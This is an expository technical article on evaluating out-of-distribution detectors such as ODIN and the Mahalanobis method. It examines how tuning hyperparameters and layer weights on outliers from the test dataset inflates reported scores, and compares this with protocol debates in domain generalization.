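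$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\left(f(x)-\hat{\mu}_{\hat{c}}\right)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat{\mu}_{\hat{c}}\right)\right)$$

The detector then computes the score of $\hat{x}$. As with ODIN, the best $\varepsilon$ depends on how steep the score is on the outliers. The team chose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

The second addition is to compute a score in more than one layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers respond to whole objects. Lee and colleagues took the features at the end of each block of layers and averaged each feature over all positions in the image. For every such layer $\ell$ they estimated separate class means and a separate covariance matrix, again from training images. The detector perturbs the image afresh for each layer, with the same $\varepsilon$, and obtains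 a score $M_\ell(x)$. The final score is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, M_\ell(x)$$

The best layer depends on the outliers. When the team measured the AUROC of each layer of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early layers often scored higher than the final one on LSUN scenes and TinyImageNet objects. The detector therefore needs a way to choose the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$. An unweighted sum would require no outliers, but the team chose to learn the weights from examples.

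### The regression that learned from outliers

Logistic regression is a simple method for learning to tell two groups apart. Here it models the probability that an image is in-distribution as

$$P(\text{in-distribution} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\right)}$$

Training adjusts $b$ and the weights until the formula gives high values for the first group and low values for the second. The constant $b$ shifts the values of all images equally, so the ranking of the images depends only on the weights, as do TNR95 and AUROC.

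For each pair of an in-distribution dataset and an outlier set, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers. They trained the regression on the layer scores of these images, with the in-distribution images labelled positive and the outliers negative. When the test outliers came from SVHN, the negative training examples did too, so the regression was a supervised classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, although its only inputs were a few distances.

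The team used nested cross-validation within these 2,000 images. Cross-validation splits the images into parts, fits the regression on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this with a different part each time. The nested version runs one such loop inside another, so that the images used to choose a setting differ from those used to judge the choice. This guards against memorising individual images, but every part contains house numbers, so it does not test any other kind of outlier.

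Kamoi and Kobayashi, who followed the original code, describe a simpler split of the datasets' test images. They used 1,000 to train the regression, another 1,000 to choose settings, and the rest for testing. The totals in the two accounts match if each group of 1,000 was half in-distribution images and half outliers.

The outliers determine very few of the detector's numbers. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the counts for the penultimate layer alone are:

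| Part of the detector | Data it comes from | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | CIFAR-10 training images | 5,120 |
| Shared covariance matrix | CIFAR-10 training images | 131,328 different entries |
| Perturbation size $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10 images and outliers | one, shared by all layers |
| Layer weight $\alpha_\ell$ | CIFAR-10 images and outliers | one |

The few numbers in the last two rows still have a lot of influence because they determine how the detector uses all the others. In an invented example with two layers, a CIFAR-10 photograph scores −10 in both. A house number is a plain image, so it lies closer than usual to the class means in the early layer, scoring −6, but it lies far from them in the late layer, scoring −20. A cluttered scene scores −25 in the early layer and −12 in the late one. The table gives the final scores under three choices of weights.

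| Weights (early, late) | CIFAR-10 photograph | House number | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −14 | +13 |
| (1, 0) | −10 | −6 | −25 |
| (1, 1) | −20 | −26 | −37 |

A regression trained on house numbers could well learn weights like those in the first row, where the photograph scores 14 points above the house number, compared with 6 under equal weights. The negative weight means that the detector treats closeness to the training data in the early layer as a sign of an outlier. That holds for these house numbers but not for the scene, which now scores higher than a real CIFAR-10 photograph. A regression trained on scenes could learn the weights in the second row and wrongly accept the house number. Lee and colleagues present the regression as a safeguard because it can give nearly zero weight to a layer whose scores are useless. That is an advantage, but ordinary logistic regression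 can just as easily make a weight negative.

ODIN has less room to adapt, since a higher softmax probability counts as a sign of familiarity whatever values its two settings take. The Mahalanobis detector has its own perturbation size and a weight for every layer, which can take any value, positive or negative. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, similarly describe ODIN as using outliers to tune hyperparameters and the Mahalanobis method as using them to train an auxiliary classifier. They add that such a classifier does not transfer to other outliers or other networks, so each combination of training data, outlier set and network design needs its own. Lee and colleagues trained two network designs on each of three datasets and tested each trained network on three outlier sets, which makes 18 regressions.

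The regression came from research on adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues say they followed a strategy similar to that of Ma and colleagues (2018), who had trained a logistic regression on layer scores to detect adversarial attacks. Someone defending against a known attack can run it on their own images to produce as many negative examples as they like, but nobody can do this for unknown outliers. Lee and colleagues knew this, and in their introduction they object that ODIN's tuning on outliers is "often impossible". Yet the headline figure in the same introduction comes from detectors tuned on LSUN, the outlier set used in the test. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet, they report a TNR95 of 90.9%, against 45.6% for ODIN. They also published a second set of results for which they tuned on adversarial images instead of real outliers.

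### What each step added

Lee and colleagues published one experiment that adds the steps one at a time. It uses a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and SVHN is the outlier set.

| Detector | Chosen using SVHN images | TNR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | $T$ and $\varepsilon$ | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | nothing | 54.5% | 93.9% |
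| with perturbation | $\varepsilon$ | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | layer weights | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | $\varepsilon$ and layer weights | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain Mahalanobis score uses no outliers for fitting, yet it rejects 22 percentage points more of the SVHN house numbers than the maximum softmax probability does. Tuning on outliers therefore can't explain that gain. But the plain score is 32 points behind ODIN. It overtakes ODIN only after one of the two further steps is added, and the team tuned both steps on SVHN.

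Either step alone gives most of the improvement. The perturbation adds 38 points, the layer weights add 37, and the two together add 42, so they largely catch the same images. The perturbation's gain is striking because choosing $\varepsilon$ from a list of eleven values involves far less fitting than the regression does.

One could read the table as evidence that the detector owes its lead to the SVHN images, but that goes too far. Each step changes the method as well as the data used to tune it. A detector that looks at several layers might beat one that looks at a single layer whatever the weights, and a perturbation might help at an $\varepsilon$ chosen without outliers. To separate these effects, the table would need further rows with a preset $\varepsilon$ and equal weights. (When the team tuned on adversarial images instead of SVHN, the full detector lost part of its gain but still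 beat the baseline.)

Comparing the plain score with ODIN is also unfair in one respect, because ODIN was tuned on SVHN and the plain score was not. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN on the same kind of validation images as their own full detector, and their detector beat ODIN on all 18 pairings. This supports the claim that their detector makes better use of known outliers than ODIN, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones, because the detector's regression could learn more from the same images than ODIN's search could.

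### How the protocol spread

Later papers adopted the tuning procedure along with the detector, often to make the comparison fair. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, replaced the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent less regular distributions of features. They kept the rest of the pipeline, including the perturbation and a logistic regression over layer scores, both tuned on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers. They say they adopted Lee and colleagues' selection procedure for a fair comparison. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and LSUN as the outlier dataset, their TNR95 was 96.2%, compared with 90.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. Like Lee and colleagues, they repeated the experiments with adversarial images as the negative examples, and the example in their abstract comes from those results.

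Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the features of outliers in a trained network tend to gather around one point, which can be estimated by feeding the network random noise. Their score is the distance from that point, so larger values indicate familiar images. The point doesn't depend on the outlier set, but to combine layers they trained a logistic regression with nested cross-validation on 1,000 images from each in-distribution and outlier pair. They did the same for the Mahalanobis detector. Their benchmarks included blurred faces and bacterial DNA as well as small photographs.

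Kamoi and Kobayashi reused the original data split and added ODIN's score to the regression's inputs. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with SVHN as the outliers, this raised the AUROC from 98.3% to 99.4%. Sastry and Oore mention another detector of this type, for which Quintanilha and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on the means and standard deviations of the network's channels and got results comparable to the Mahalanobis detector's.

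The need for outliers could also extend to training the classifier. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses a method that trains classifiers on a large collection of unrelated images, with two settings that control how strongly those images affect the training. When the paper combined this method with the Mahalanobis detector, it also tuned those two settings on in-distribution images and outliers, on the grounds that the detector required such data anyway. When it combined the method with Sastry and Oore's detector, which needs no outliers for tuning, it assumed no access to the test outliers.

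*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) trained a similar regression on adversarial images only, without outliers, and *Igeood* (2022) reported results for both adversarial and outlier validation data. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on the entire test set to make them strong baselines. This is oracle tuning, and the paper stated that the resulting numbers were only an upper bound.

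The name "Mahalanobis detector" therefore covers several different procedures. The open-source library pytorch-ood implements the method from Lee and colleagues' paper, but its *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* describes only class centres, a shared covariance matrix and an optional perturbation, with no regression over layers. Depending on $\varepsilon$, this corresponds to the 54.5% row or the 92.3% row of the SVHN experiment. To get the 96.4% in the last row, a user would also need the layer weights and SVHN images to fit them on.

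## Why is it a problem if the tuning and test images are different images?

Liang et al. and Lee et al. both tuned their detectors on different images from the ones they tested on, so they avoided the familiar error of fitting a model to its test images.

ODIN's search was also small relative to its data. It compared 210 combinations of temperature and perturbation size on 1,000 outliers. If a combination truly accepts 5% of outliers, its measured rate on 1,000 of them will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. In the worst case, where all 210 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, noise from the outliers alone would make the luckiest look about two points better than it really was, compared with ODIN's headline improvement of 30 points. The real effect was probably smaller, because neighbouring combinations rank images almost identically.

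Luck in the search also can't inflate the published score, because the team reported FPR95 on the remaining images. A lucky result on the tuning images could only have led the team to choose a worse setting and report a worse score. The published figures are therefore fair estimates of how well each tuned detector recognises further images from the same outlier set, though critics object that this is the wrong thing to estimate.

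### What the tuning images give away

A random split puts different images in the tuning and test sets, but both sets still share the features common to the whole dataset. Every SVHN photograph shows a house number, and every image in LSUN (resize) is a scene shrunk by the same procedure. The search therefore has information about the type of outlier in the test, and the resulting score measures how well a detector finds outliers of a known type.

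Both teams had a harder problem in mind than detecting new images from a familiar outlier set. Liang and colleagues write in their introduction that a deployed network often has "very little control over the testing data distribution" and needs to recognise new kinds of inputs. For that purpose, the number of outlier sets matters more than the number of images. ODIN's seven sets supplied more than 60,000 test outliers, enough to measure FPR95 on any one set to within about a percentage point. But they provide at most seven observations about how well the detector would handle an eighth type of outlier, and effectively fewer, because two pairs of sets come from the same photographs and two sets are noise. With same-dataset tuning, none of the seven sets tests the detector on a type of outlier that was not used for tuning.

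Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on adversarial attacks that separates the effect of new images from the effect of new attack types. They trained logistic regressions to tell ordinary images from attacked ones, using 10% of the original test images for training and the rest for evaluation. In the "known attack" condition, the same attack method produced the training and test examples. In the "unknown attack" condition, the training examples came from FGSM, which changes an image in a single step, and the test examples came from other methods, including BIM, which takes many small steps. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The density detector is an earlier method that combines the density of an image's features with the maximum softmax probability.

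| Detector and network | Test attack | Known attack | Unknown attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density detector, DenseNet | BIM | 96.8% | 3.1% |
| Mahalanobis, DenseNet | BIM | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |

The density detector's AUROC of 3.1% on BIM is far worse than guessing. It scored nearly all the attacked images as more normal than the ordinary ones, presumably because the regression had learned a pattern from FGSM that BIM reverses. This failure could not have been predicted from its 96.8% on held-out FGSM images. The Mahalanobis detector lost almost nothing on BIM and 13 points on DeepFool. Adversarial images differ from natural outliers, but the experiment shows that a detector that scores well on new images of a known type may do almost as well on another type or fail completely.

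### Why separate tuning gives a lower average error

Same-dataset tuning has a second advantage when a paper reports several outlier sets, because each set gets its own settings. Let $\theta$ stand for all of a detector's settings together, which for ODIN means a pair $(T, \varepsilon)$. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the FPR95 of that setting on outlier set $k$, and let there be $K$ sets. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{\theta} e_k(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k(\theta')$$

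The left side is the average error when every outlier set gets its own best setting. The middle is the average error of the best single setting. The right side is the average error of a setting $\theta'$ that the designers chose elsewhere, for example on a different outlier set, and used for every outlier set.

On any one outlier set, the best setting for that set does at least as well as any other setting. Averaged over the sets, choosing the best setting for each set therefore does at least as well as using any single setting throughout, including the best one, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because no single setting can beat the best single setting.

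Suppose a detector has two possible settings, A and B, with these invented results:

| Setting | FPR95, outlier set 1 | FPR95, outlier set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Tuned separately for each set | 5% (A) | 5% (B) | 5% |

A paper that tunes separately for each set reports 5% for both. But an operator has to pick A or B, and if both types of outlier turn up equally often, either choice lets through 12.5% of them. To get the published 5%, the operator would have to use A for outliers from set 1 and B for outliers from set 2, but anyone who could tell which set an image came from would already know it was an outlier.

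Running both versions and rejecting any image that either one rejects doesn't recover the published result either. This would catch at least 95% of both types of outlier, but each version also rejects 5% of ordinary images, so together they could reject up to 10%. To get back to 5%, the operator would have to lower the thresholds, which would let more outliers through.

A stricter protocol, such as tuning on one set and testing on the other, can make the same detector look worse than it is. If the designers tune on set 1, they choose A, which lets through 20% of set 2. If they tune on set 2, they choose B, which lets through 20% of set 1. The average is therefore 20%, which is worse than using either setting for both sets. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because its right side assumes one setting for all sets. For an operator who faces an equal mix of the two types, 5% is too optimistic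 and 20% too pessimistic.

The inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. If one setting is best on every outlier set, the left side and the middle are equal. This was nearly the case for ODIN on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where six of seven searches gave the same settings. Even when the searches give different values, the gap may be small, because two values of $\varepsilon$ can give nearly the same FPR95. How much a detector loses has to be measured by experiment, and the measured losses range from nothing to tens of points.

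### Detectors with many settings, and baselines with none

More settings usually make the bias larger. Suppose the detector in the example originally had only setting C, with an FPR95 of 12% on both sets, and its designers then add A and B. With separate tuning, the reported average falls from 12% to 5%, but the best single setting is still C, at 12%. The paper would report a gain of seven points, even though an operator, who has to choose one setting, could not install a better detector than before.

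Tuning separately on each outlier set favors detectors with more settings to choose from, whether or not the extra settings help against unknown outliers. Adding a setting cannot raise the lowest error on any one set, and it lowers that error whenever the new setting happens to suit the set. It is harder to lower the best average error that a single setting achieves, because the new setting has to do well across the sets. A useful new setting lowers both figures, so a flexible detector is not bad in itself.

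The extreme case is a neural network trained from scratch to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. It has millions of parameters, but its training and test images can be completely separate, so the defence of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector would apply to it in full. Yet few people would accept its score as evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs in general. Shafaei and colleagues included such classifiers in their re-evaluation and found nearly perfect accuracy on the outlier type used in training, but 68% on a third dataset. Across the methods they compared, accuracy tended to be overestimated most for those with more freedom to adapt.

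ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector lie between this extreme and the maximum softmax probability. That baseline has no settings besides the threshold, so all three averages in the inequality are equal, and an operator could expect its reported error given the same mix of outliers. The reported error of a separately tuned detector may not be achievable in use, so comparing the two can reverse their ranking. If the baseline has an FPR95 of 10% on both invented sets, the detector with settings A and B appears better when tuned separately on each set, with an average of 5%. With either setting fixed, its average is 12.5%, which is worse than the baseline's.

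ODIN's search grid also included $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, where ODIN is identical to the baseline, the maximum softmax probability. The search chose the settings with the lowest FPR95 on the tuning images, so ODIN could never do worse than the baseline on those images. With 1,000 outliers for tuning, it was unlikely to do much worse on the test images. ODIN's wins over the baseline on every outlier set are therefore weak evidence in its favour. The size of the gains is better evidence, because including the baseline in the grid does not guarantee any gain.

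The comparisons by Lee and colleagues fit this account. When they tuned ODIN on outliers from the test dataset, its TNR95 was higher than the baseline's on all 18 pairings, but its AUROC was lower on four of them, all with networks trained on SVHN. Tuning for the error rate at one threshold does not prevent AUROC from falling. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, ODIN's TNR95 could also fall below the baseline's. With SVHN as the outliers and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN rejected 12.2% of the SVHN images, compared with 20.3% for the baseline.

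### What the researchers said about it

Liang and colleagues thought the problem was minor. When they introduce the detector, they say its settings are chosen on "some" outlier dataset and add in brackets that the choice of dataset "appears to be unimportant". In terms of the inequality, they are claiming that one setting is nearly the best on every outlier dataset. Their evidence does bear on this claim. With $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet had a low FPR95 on every outlier set they tried, and they also tested settings on outlier sets other than the one used for tuning. But all the networks in these checks were trained on CIFAR-10, while several of the largest differences between chosen settings occurred on CIFAR-100. If the choice was unimportant, a single search for each network would have given almost the same main results as the 28 separate searches and avoided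 the dispute.

Lee and colleagues disagreed with them, at least in principle. They called such tuning "often impossible", even though their headline comparison with ODIN relies on it. Their introduction gives that comparison without qualification, but their main table separates the results of tuning on outliers from those of tuning on adversarial images. They explain that they added the adversarial results because outliers for validation might not be available in practice.

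Shafaei and colleagues object more strongly, writing that learning to separate ordinary images from outliers with only two datasets "can yield optimistic results", since the outliers met in use may look nothing like the ones used for training. They distinguish "known unknowns", outliers of types the designers have seen, from "unknown unknowns", outliers of types they have not seen, and argue that detectors should be judged on the second kind. *Generalized ODIN* adds that outlier data are "generally hard to define a-priori" and that selecting them can bias the learning. It says the original ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors unsurprisingly score higher than versions tuned without outliers, because the originals "gain advantage from using OoD data".

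The disagreement is over how much it helped to know the outlier type during tuning. Liang and colleagues thought it helped ODIN very little, but their critics thought it helped enough to make the scores an unreliable guide to practice. Nobody in this exchange claims that the teams tuned on their test images, or defends knowing the outlier type as realistic for unknown inputs.

### When the outlier type is known

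Same-dataset tuning is appropriate when the outliers a detector encounters in use will come from the same source as the tuning outliers. Suppose a machine photographs envelopes to read their handwritten postcodes, and some envelopes regularly arrive face down. Its operator can collect pictures of the backs of envelopes, tune a detector on some of them and test it on the rest. Later face-down envelopes will resemble those in the pictures, so the test score is a reasonable prediction of how often the detector will catch them.

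In that situation, though, the maximum softmax probability is no longer the right baseline. An operator with 1,000 pictures of a recurring fault can train an ordinary classifier to recognise it, and the near-perfect accuracy that Shafaei and colleagues measured on known types suggests that such a classifier would be hard to beat. ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector might still be preferable if there are too few pictures to train a classifier, or if the operator hopes that the detector will also catch other faults, although its score on the known fault can't show whether it will.

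Knowing the types doesn't always justify tuning for each one separately. If the same machine sees several faults in unpredictable order, it needs one setting for all of them. Its operator should minimise the average error, weighting each fault by how often it occurs. If the faults are equally common, this minimum is the middle term of the inequality. Separate settings make sense only if the operator knows in advance which fault to expect, for example because each machine has its own type of fault. Shafaei and colleagues similarly allow for prior knowledge of how common outliers are and what risk they carry, and leave those choices to whoever applies the detector.

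### The same dispute in domain generalization

Researchers in domain generalization have a closely related problem. They train a classifier on images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on a domain absent from training, such as sketches. They also have to choose the classifier's settings, and the settings that work best on cartoons may not work best on sketches. This raises the question of whether they should be allowed to use some sketches to make that choice.

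*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied tuning and testing on different images from the same domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split each domain 80/20, using the larger part for training and final evaluation and the smaller part to choose settings. Oracle selection chooses settings using the smaller part of the test domain, and they did not consider it valid for benchmarking.

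They also limited the oracle to 20 combinations of settings per algorithm and did not let it use the test domain to decide when to stop training. ODIN's search tried 210 combinations on each outlier set. They warn that without some restriction the results could be meaningless, since one could simply train on the test domain. They note that their oracle scores could be too high because of the access to the test domain, or too low because of the limit on combinations. They still consider such scores useful for studying an algorithm that has no good selection method yet, as long as nobody compares them with baselines tuned without an oracle. ODIN's comparison with the maximum softmax probability resembles the comparison they rule out, except that this baseline had no settings to tune.

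Their main recommendation is that a method should include a rule for choosing its settings, and they call a method without one incomplete. By this standard, the instructions for finding $\varepsilon$ are as much a part of ODIN as the formula that uses it. If those instructions require 1,000 examples of the outliers ODIN will later have to detect, ODIN is complete only for outliers that are known in advance.

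Tuning every method under the same rules can change what researchers conclude about a whole field. In the published version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms under the same conditions, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Outlier detectors may not show the same result, but this finding shows why the tuning rules deserve as much attention as the algorithms.

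In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured something close to the three terms of the inequality. They criticised choosing different settings for each test domain and compared it with choosing one model for two or three test domains together. In one experiment, the test domains were grass, outdoor scenes and water, taken from NICO++, a dataset of photographs that groups objects by their surroundings. The figures are accuracies, so higher is better.

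| How the settings were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separately for each test domain | 75.5% |
| Once for all three test domains | 75.0% |
| Without the test domains | 74.3% |

Making a separate choice for each test domain gained 1.3 points over choosing without the test domains. Requiring a single choice for all three domains removed about 40% of that gain. The rest remained because the choice still depended on the test domains. In the other three experiments, separate choices gained between 0.07 and 0.8 points, and a single choice removed between 35% and 79% of the gain. These gains are small and concern classification accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is for ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector.

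Yu and colleagues also point out that information can leak even when the final choice of settings uses no test data, because researchers may already have narrowed the search range after seeing what worked on the test domain. A short list of $\varepsilon$ values for an outlier detector could leak information in the same way, so a strict protocol has to cover how the list was made as well as how a value is chosen from it.

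Alternatives to tuning on the test distribution are easier to find in domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that worked best on the one left out, assuming that the test domain is drawn from the same wider collection of domains. A detector's training data usually contain no outliers, so its designers have to get outliers from another source or use substitutes.

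## How far do the original scores fall when the tuning data change?

Both original papers contain enough data for a partial answer. Each team kept the trained network and the test outliers the same and changed only the images used to choose the settings. Liang and colleagues swapped one outlier set for another, while Lee and colleagues replaced real outliers with adversarial images. Mondal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that designers often choose their tuning outliers ad hoc, so the question is still current. The averages below are computed from the papers' published figures.

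### ODIN tuned on one outlier set and tested on another

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately on 1,000 images from each of their seven outlier sets, using the two networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each choice, they measured FPR95 on the test images of all seven sets. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five sets of photographs, leaving out the two noise sets as test outliers because nearly every setting rejects nearly all the noise.

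| Tuning outliers | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The same set as each test | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 7.3% | 23.5% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| LSUN (crop) | 10.5% | 27.3% |
| LSUN (resize) | 7.3% | 23.4% |
| iSUN | 7.3% | 23.6% |
| Either noise set | 7.3% | 25.2% |
| None (maximum softmax probability) | 37.1% | 39.0% |

(The published tables label two columns "LSUN (c)", for the cropped version. The second must be LSUN (resize), which otherwise has no column. The two noise rows also seem to have swapped labels, judging by the main results, but that doesn't affect these averages.)

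The first row shows same-dataset tuning. In most of the other rows, one of the five test sets is also the tuning set, which makes the average FPR95 slightly too low. When the tuning and test photographs always come from different sets, FPR95 averages 8.4% on the DenseNet and 25.0% on the Wide ResNet, which is 2.2 and 3.1 points higher than with same-dataset tuning. ODIN's original lead over the baseline was 31 points on the DenseNet and 17 on the Wide ResNet, and it keeps 93% and 82% of that lead.

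These figures mostly support the team's conclusion that settings tuned on different outlier sets can give quite similar error rates. However, six of the seven DenseNet searches chose $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, so six of the published columns are identical and the table compares only two detectors.

The other detector was tuned on LSUN (crop), where the search chose $\varepsilon = 0$. On the three sets of shrunk photographs, this setting roughly doubles FPR95, from 7.5% to 14.9% on TinyImageNet, from 4.8% to 10.4% on LSUN and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN. In the other direction, $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ raises FPR95 on LSUN (crop) from 8.1% to 13.8%.

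The gradients may explain this. The score is usually less steep on outliers than on CIFAR-10 images, but the team noted in the first version of the paper that LSUN (crop) was an exception. Tuning on LSUN (crop) therefore turns the perturbation off, even for the outlier sets where it would have helped.

This would have been hard to predict from the images alone, because two outlier sets can be almost equally unlike CIFAR-100, at least by one measure, and still need different settings. The team also measured how far each set of photographs lies from CIFAR-100, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that grows as two collections of images become less alike. The cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN were almost equally far away, at 0.41 and 0.43, while the three shrunk sets were between 0.09 and 0.12. Yet on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet the best $\varepsilon$ was 0.0020 for cropped TinyImageNet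 and 0.0038 for cropped LSUN.

Tuning on LSUN (crop) gives $\varepsilon = 0$ and $T = 1000$ on both networks, so its row in the table also shows the effect of temperature alone. Temperature accounts for 86% of the gain from same-dataset tuning on the DenseNet and 69% on the Wide ResNet. All 14 searches on these two networks, including those on noise, gave $T = 1000$. On CIFAR-10, ODIN would therefore have achieved most of its improvement whichever outlier set it was tuned on.

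On the Wide ResNet, the searches chose six different values of $\varepsilon$, but using a single setting still loses little. The best single setting in the table has an average FPR95 of 23.4%, compared with 21.9% for separate settings. The gap between the first two terms of the inequality in the previous section is therefore at most about 1.5 points on the Wide ResNet and 1.1 on the DenseNet.

Whether this result holds for CIFAR-100 is less clear, because the team published no such tables for it. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the chosen $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038 and the temperature $T$ dropped to 1 for noise, so the wrong tuning set could well have lowered the scores more. A larger drop seems less likely on the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, where $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.0024 to 0.0038, no wider a range than on CIFAR-10, and $T$ was 1000 throughout.

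The outlier sets are also closely related. Tuning on shrunk LSUN photographs and testing on iSUN, for example, hardly changes the type of image, since both datasets consist of scenes. None of the seven sets resembles SVHN, which mattered a great deal in the Mahalanobis paper.

### Adversarial images in place of real outliers

Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and their own Mahalanobis detector twice for each of their 18 pairings of a trained network with an outlier set. They first used real images from the outlier set, then adversarial images made from in-distribution images with the single-step attack FGSM. For ODIN they searched all 44 combinations of four temperatures and eleven values of $\varepsilon$. For the Mahalanobis detector they chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights.

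The table gives TNR95, so higher is better. In the last two columns, the first number comes from tuning on real outliers and the second from tuning on adversarial images. The baseline's score is the same in both cases.

| Network and training data | Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2% | 86.2% → 70.5% | 90.8% → 89.6% |
| | TinyImageNet | 58.9% | 92.4% → 87.1% | 95.0% → 94.9% |
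| | LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% → 92.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7% | 70.6% → 39.8% | 82.5% → 62.2% |
| | TinyImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% → 43.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% |
| | LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% → 42.1% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 71.7% → 69.3% | 96.8% → 97.5% |
| | TinyImageNet | 79.8% | 84.1% → 79.8% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| | LSUN | 77.1% | 81.1% → 77.1% | 100% → 100% |
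| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% → 40.3% | 96.4% → 75.8% |
| | TinyImageNet | 44.7% | 72.5% → 69.6% | 97.1% → 95.5% |
| | LSUN | 45.4% | 73.8% → 70.0% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% → 12.2% | 91.9% → 41.9% |
| | TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% → 33.5% | 90.9% → 70.3% |
| | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% → 31.6% | 90.9% → 56.6% |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% → 79.8% | 98.4% → 94.1% |
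| | TinyImageNet | 79.0% | 82.1% → 80.5% | 99.9% → 99.2% |
| | LSUN | 74.3% | 77.3% → 76.3% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

Averaged over all 18 pairings, the baseline rejects 48.1% of outliers. ODIN falls from 72.0% to 60.9% and the Mahalanobis detector from 94.7% to 86.2%. ODIN therefore keeps about half of its average gain over the baseline, and the Mahalanobis detector keeps about four fifths.

The losses varied widely between pairings, which the averages don't show. The Mahalanobis detector lost at least 20 points on five pairings and less than five on the other 13. Its median loss was 0.75 points, and on two pairings it scored slightly higher when tuned on adversarial images than on real outliers. ODIN had a median loss of 3.9 points. It lost 14 points or more on the same five pairings and on one other, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with SVHN.

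In their introduction, Lee and colleagues claim that their detector can be tuned without outliers "while maintaining its performance". This is fair for 13 of the 18 pairings but not for the other five. They also say that their detector tuned on adversarial images beats ODIN tuned on real outliers. By TNR95, this holds for all but three pairings, each of which uses SVHN as the outlier dataset.

On average, the Mahalanobis detector's scores fell less than ODIN's, even though it has more settings and detectors with more settings usually benefit more from same-dataset tuning (see the previous section). A plausible reason is that its basic score detects many outliers without tuning, whereas ODIN without its two settings is just the baseline. The size of the drop depends on both the number of settings and how well the detector works when they are wrong.

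### What a fall in the score can and cannot show

Switching to adversarial images could lower the score in two ways. The designers no longer know what the test outliers look like, and they tune on artificial images that may not resemble any natural outlier. ODIN's cross-dataset tables are easier to interpret in this respect because most of the replacement sets are real photographs.

On one pairing, tuning on adversarial images clearly did harm. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet and SVHN, ODIN fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the baseline's 20.3%. The search grid included the baseline, so designers could have kept it without knowing anything about SVHN. At least eight of the 50 points lost are therefore due to the adversarial images, which led the search to worse settings. The remaining 42 points are harder to assign, because a different outlier-free method might have done better than the baseline.

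On the SVHN-trained DenseNet, the search on adversarial images apparently chose the baseline, since ODIN's results match the baseline's on all three outlier sets and all five measures in the paper. Tuning on adversarial images made detection no worse than the baseline there, but it eliminated the improvement ODIN was meant to provide.

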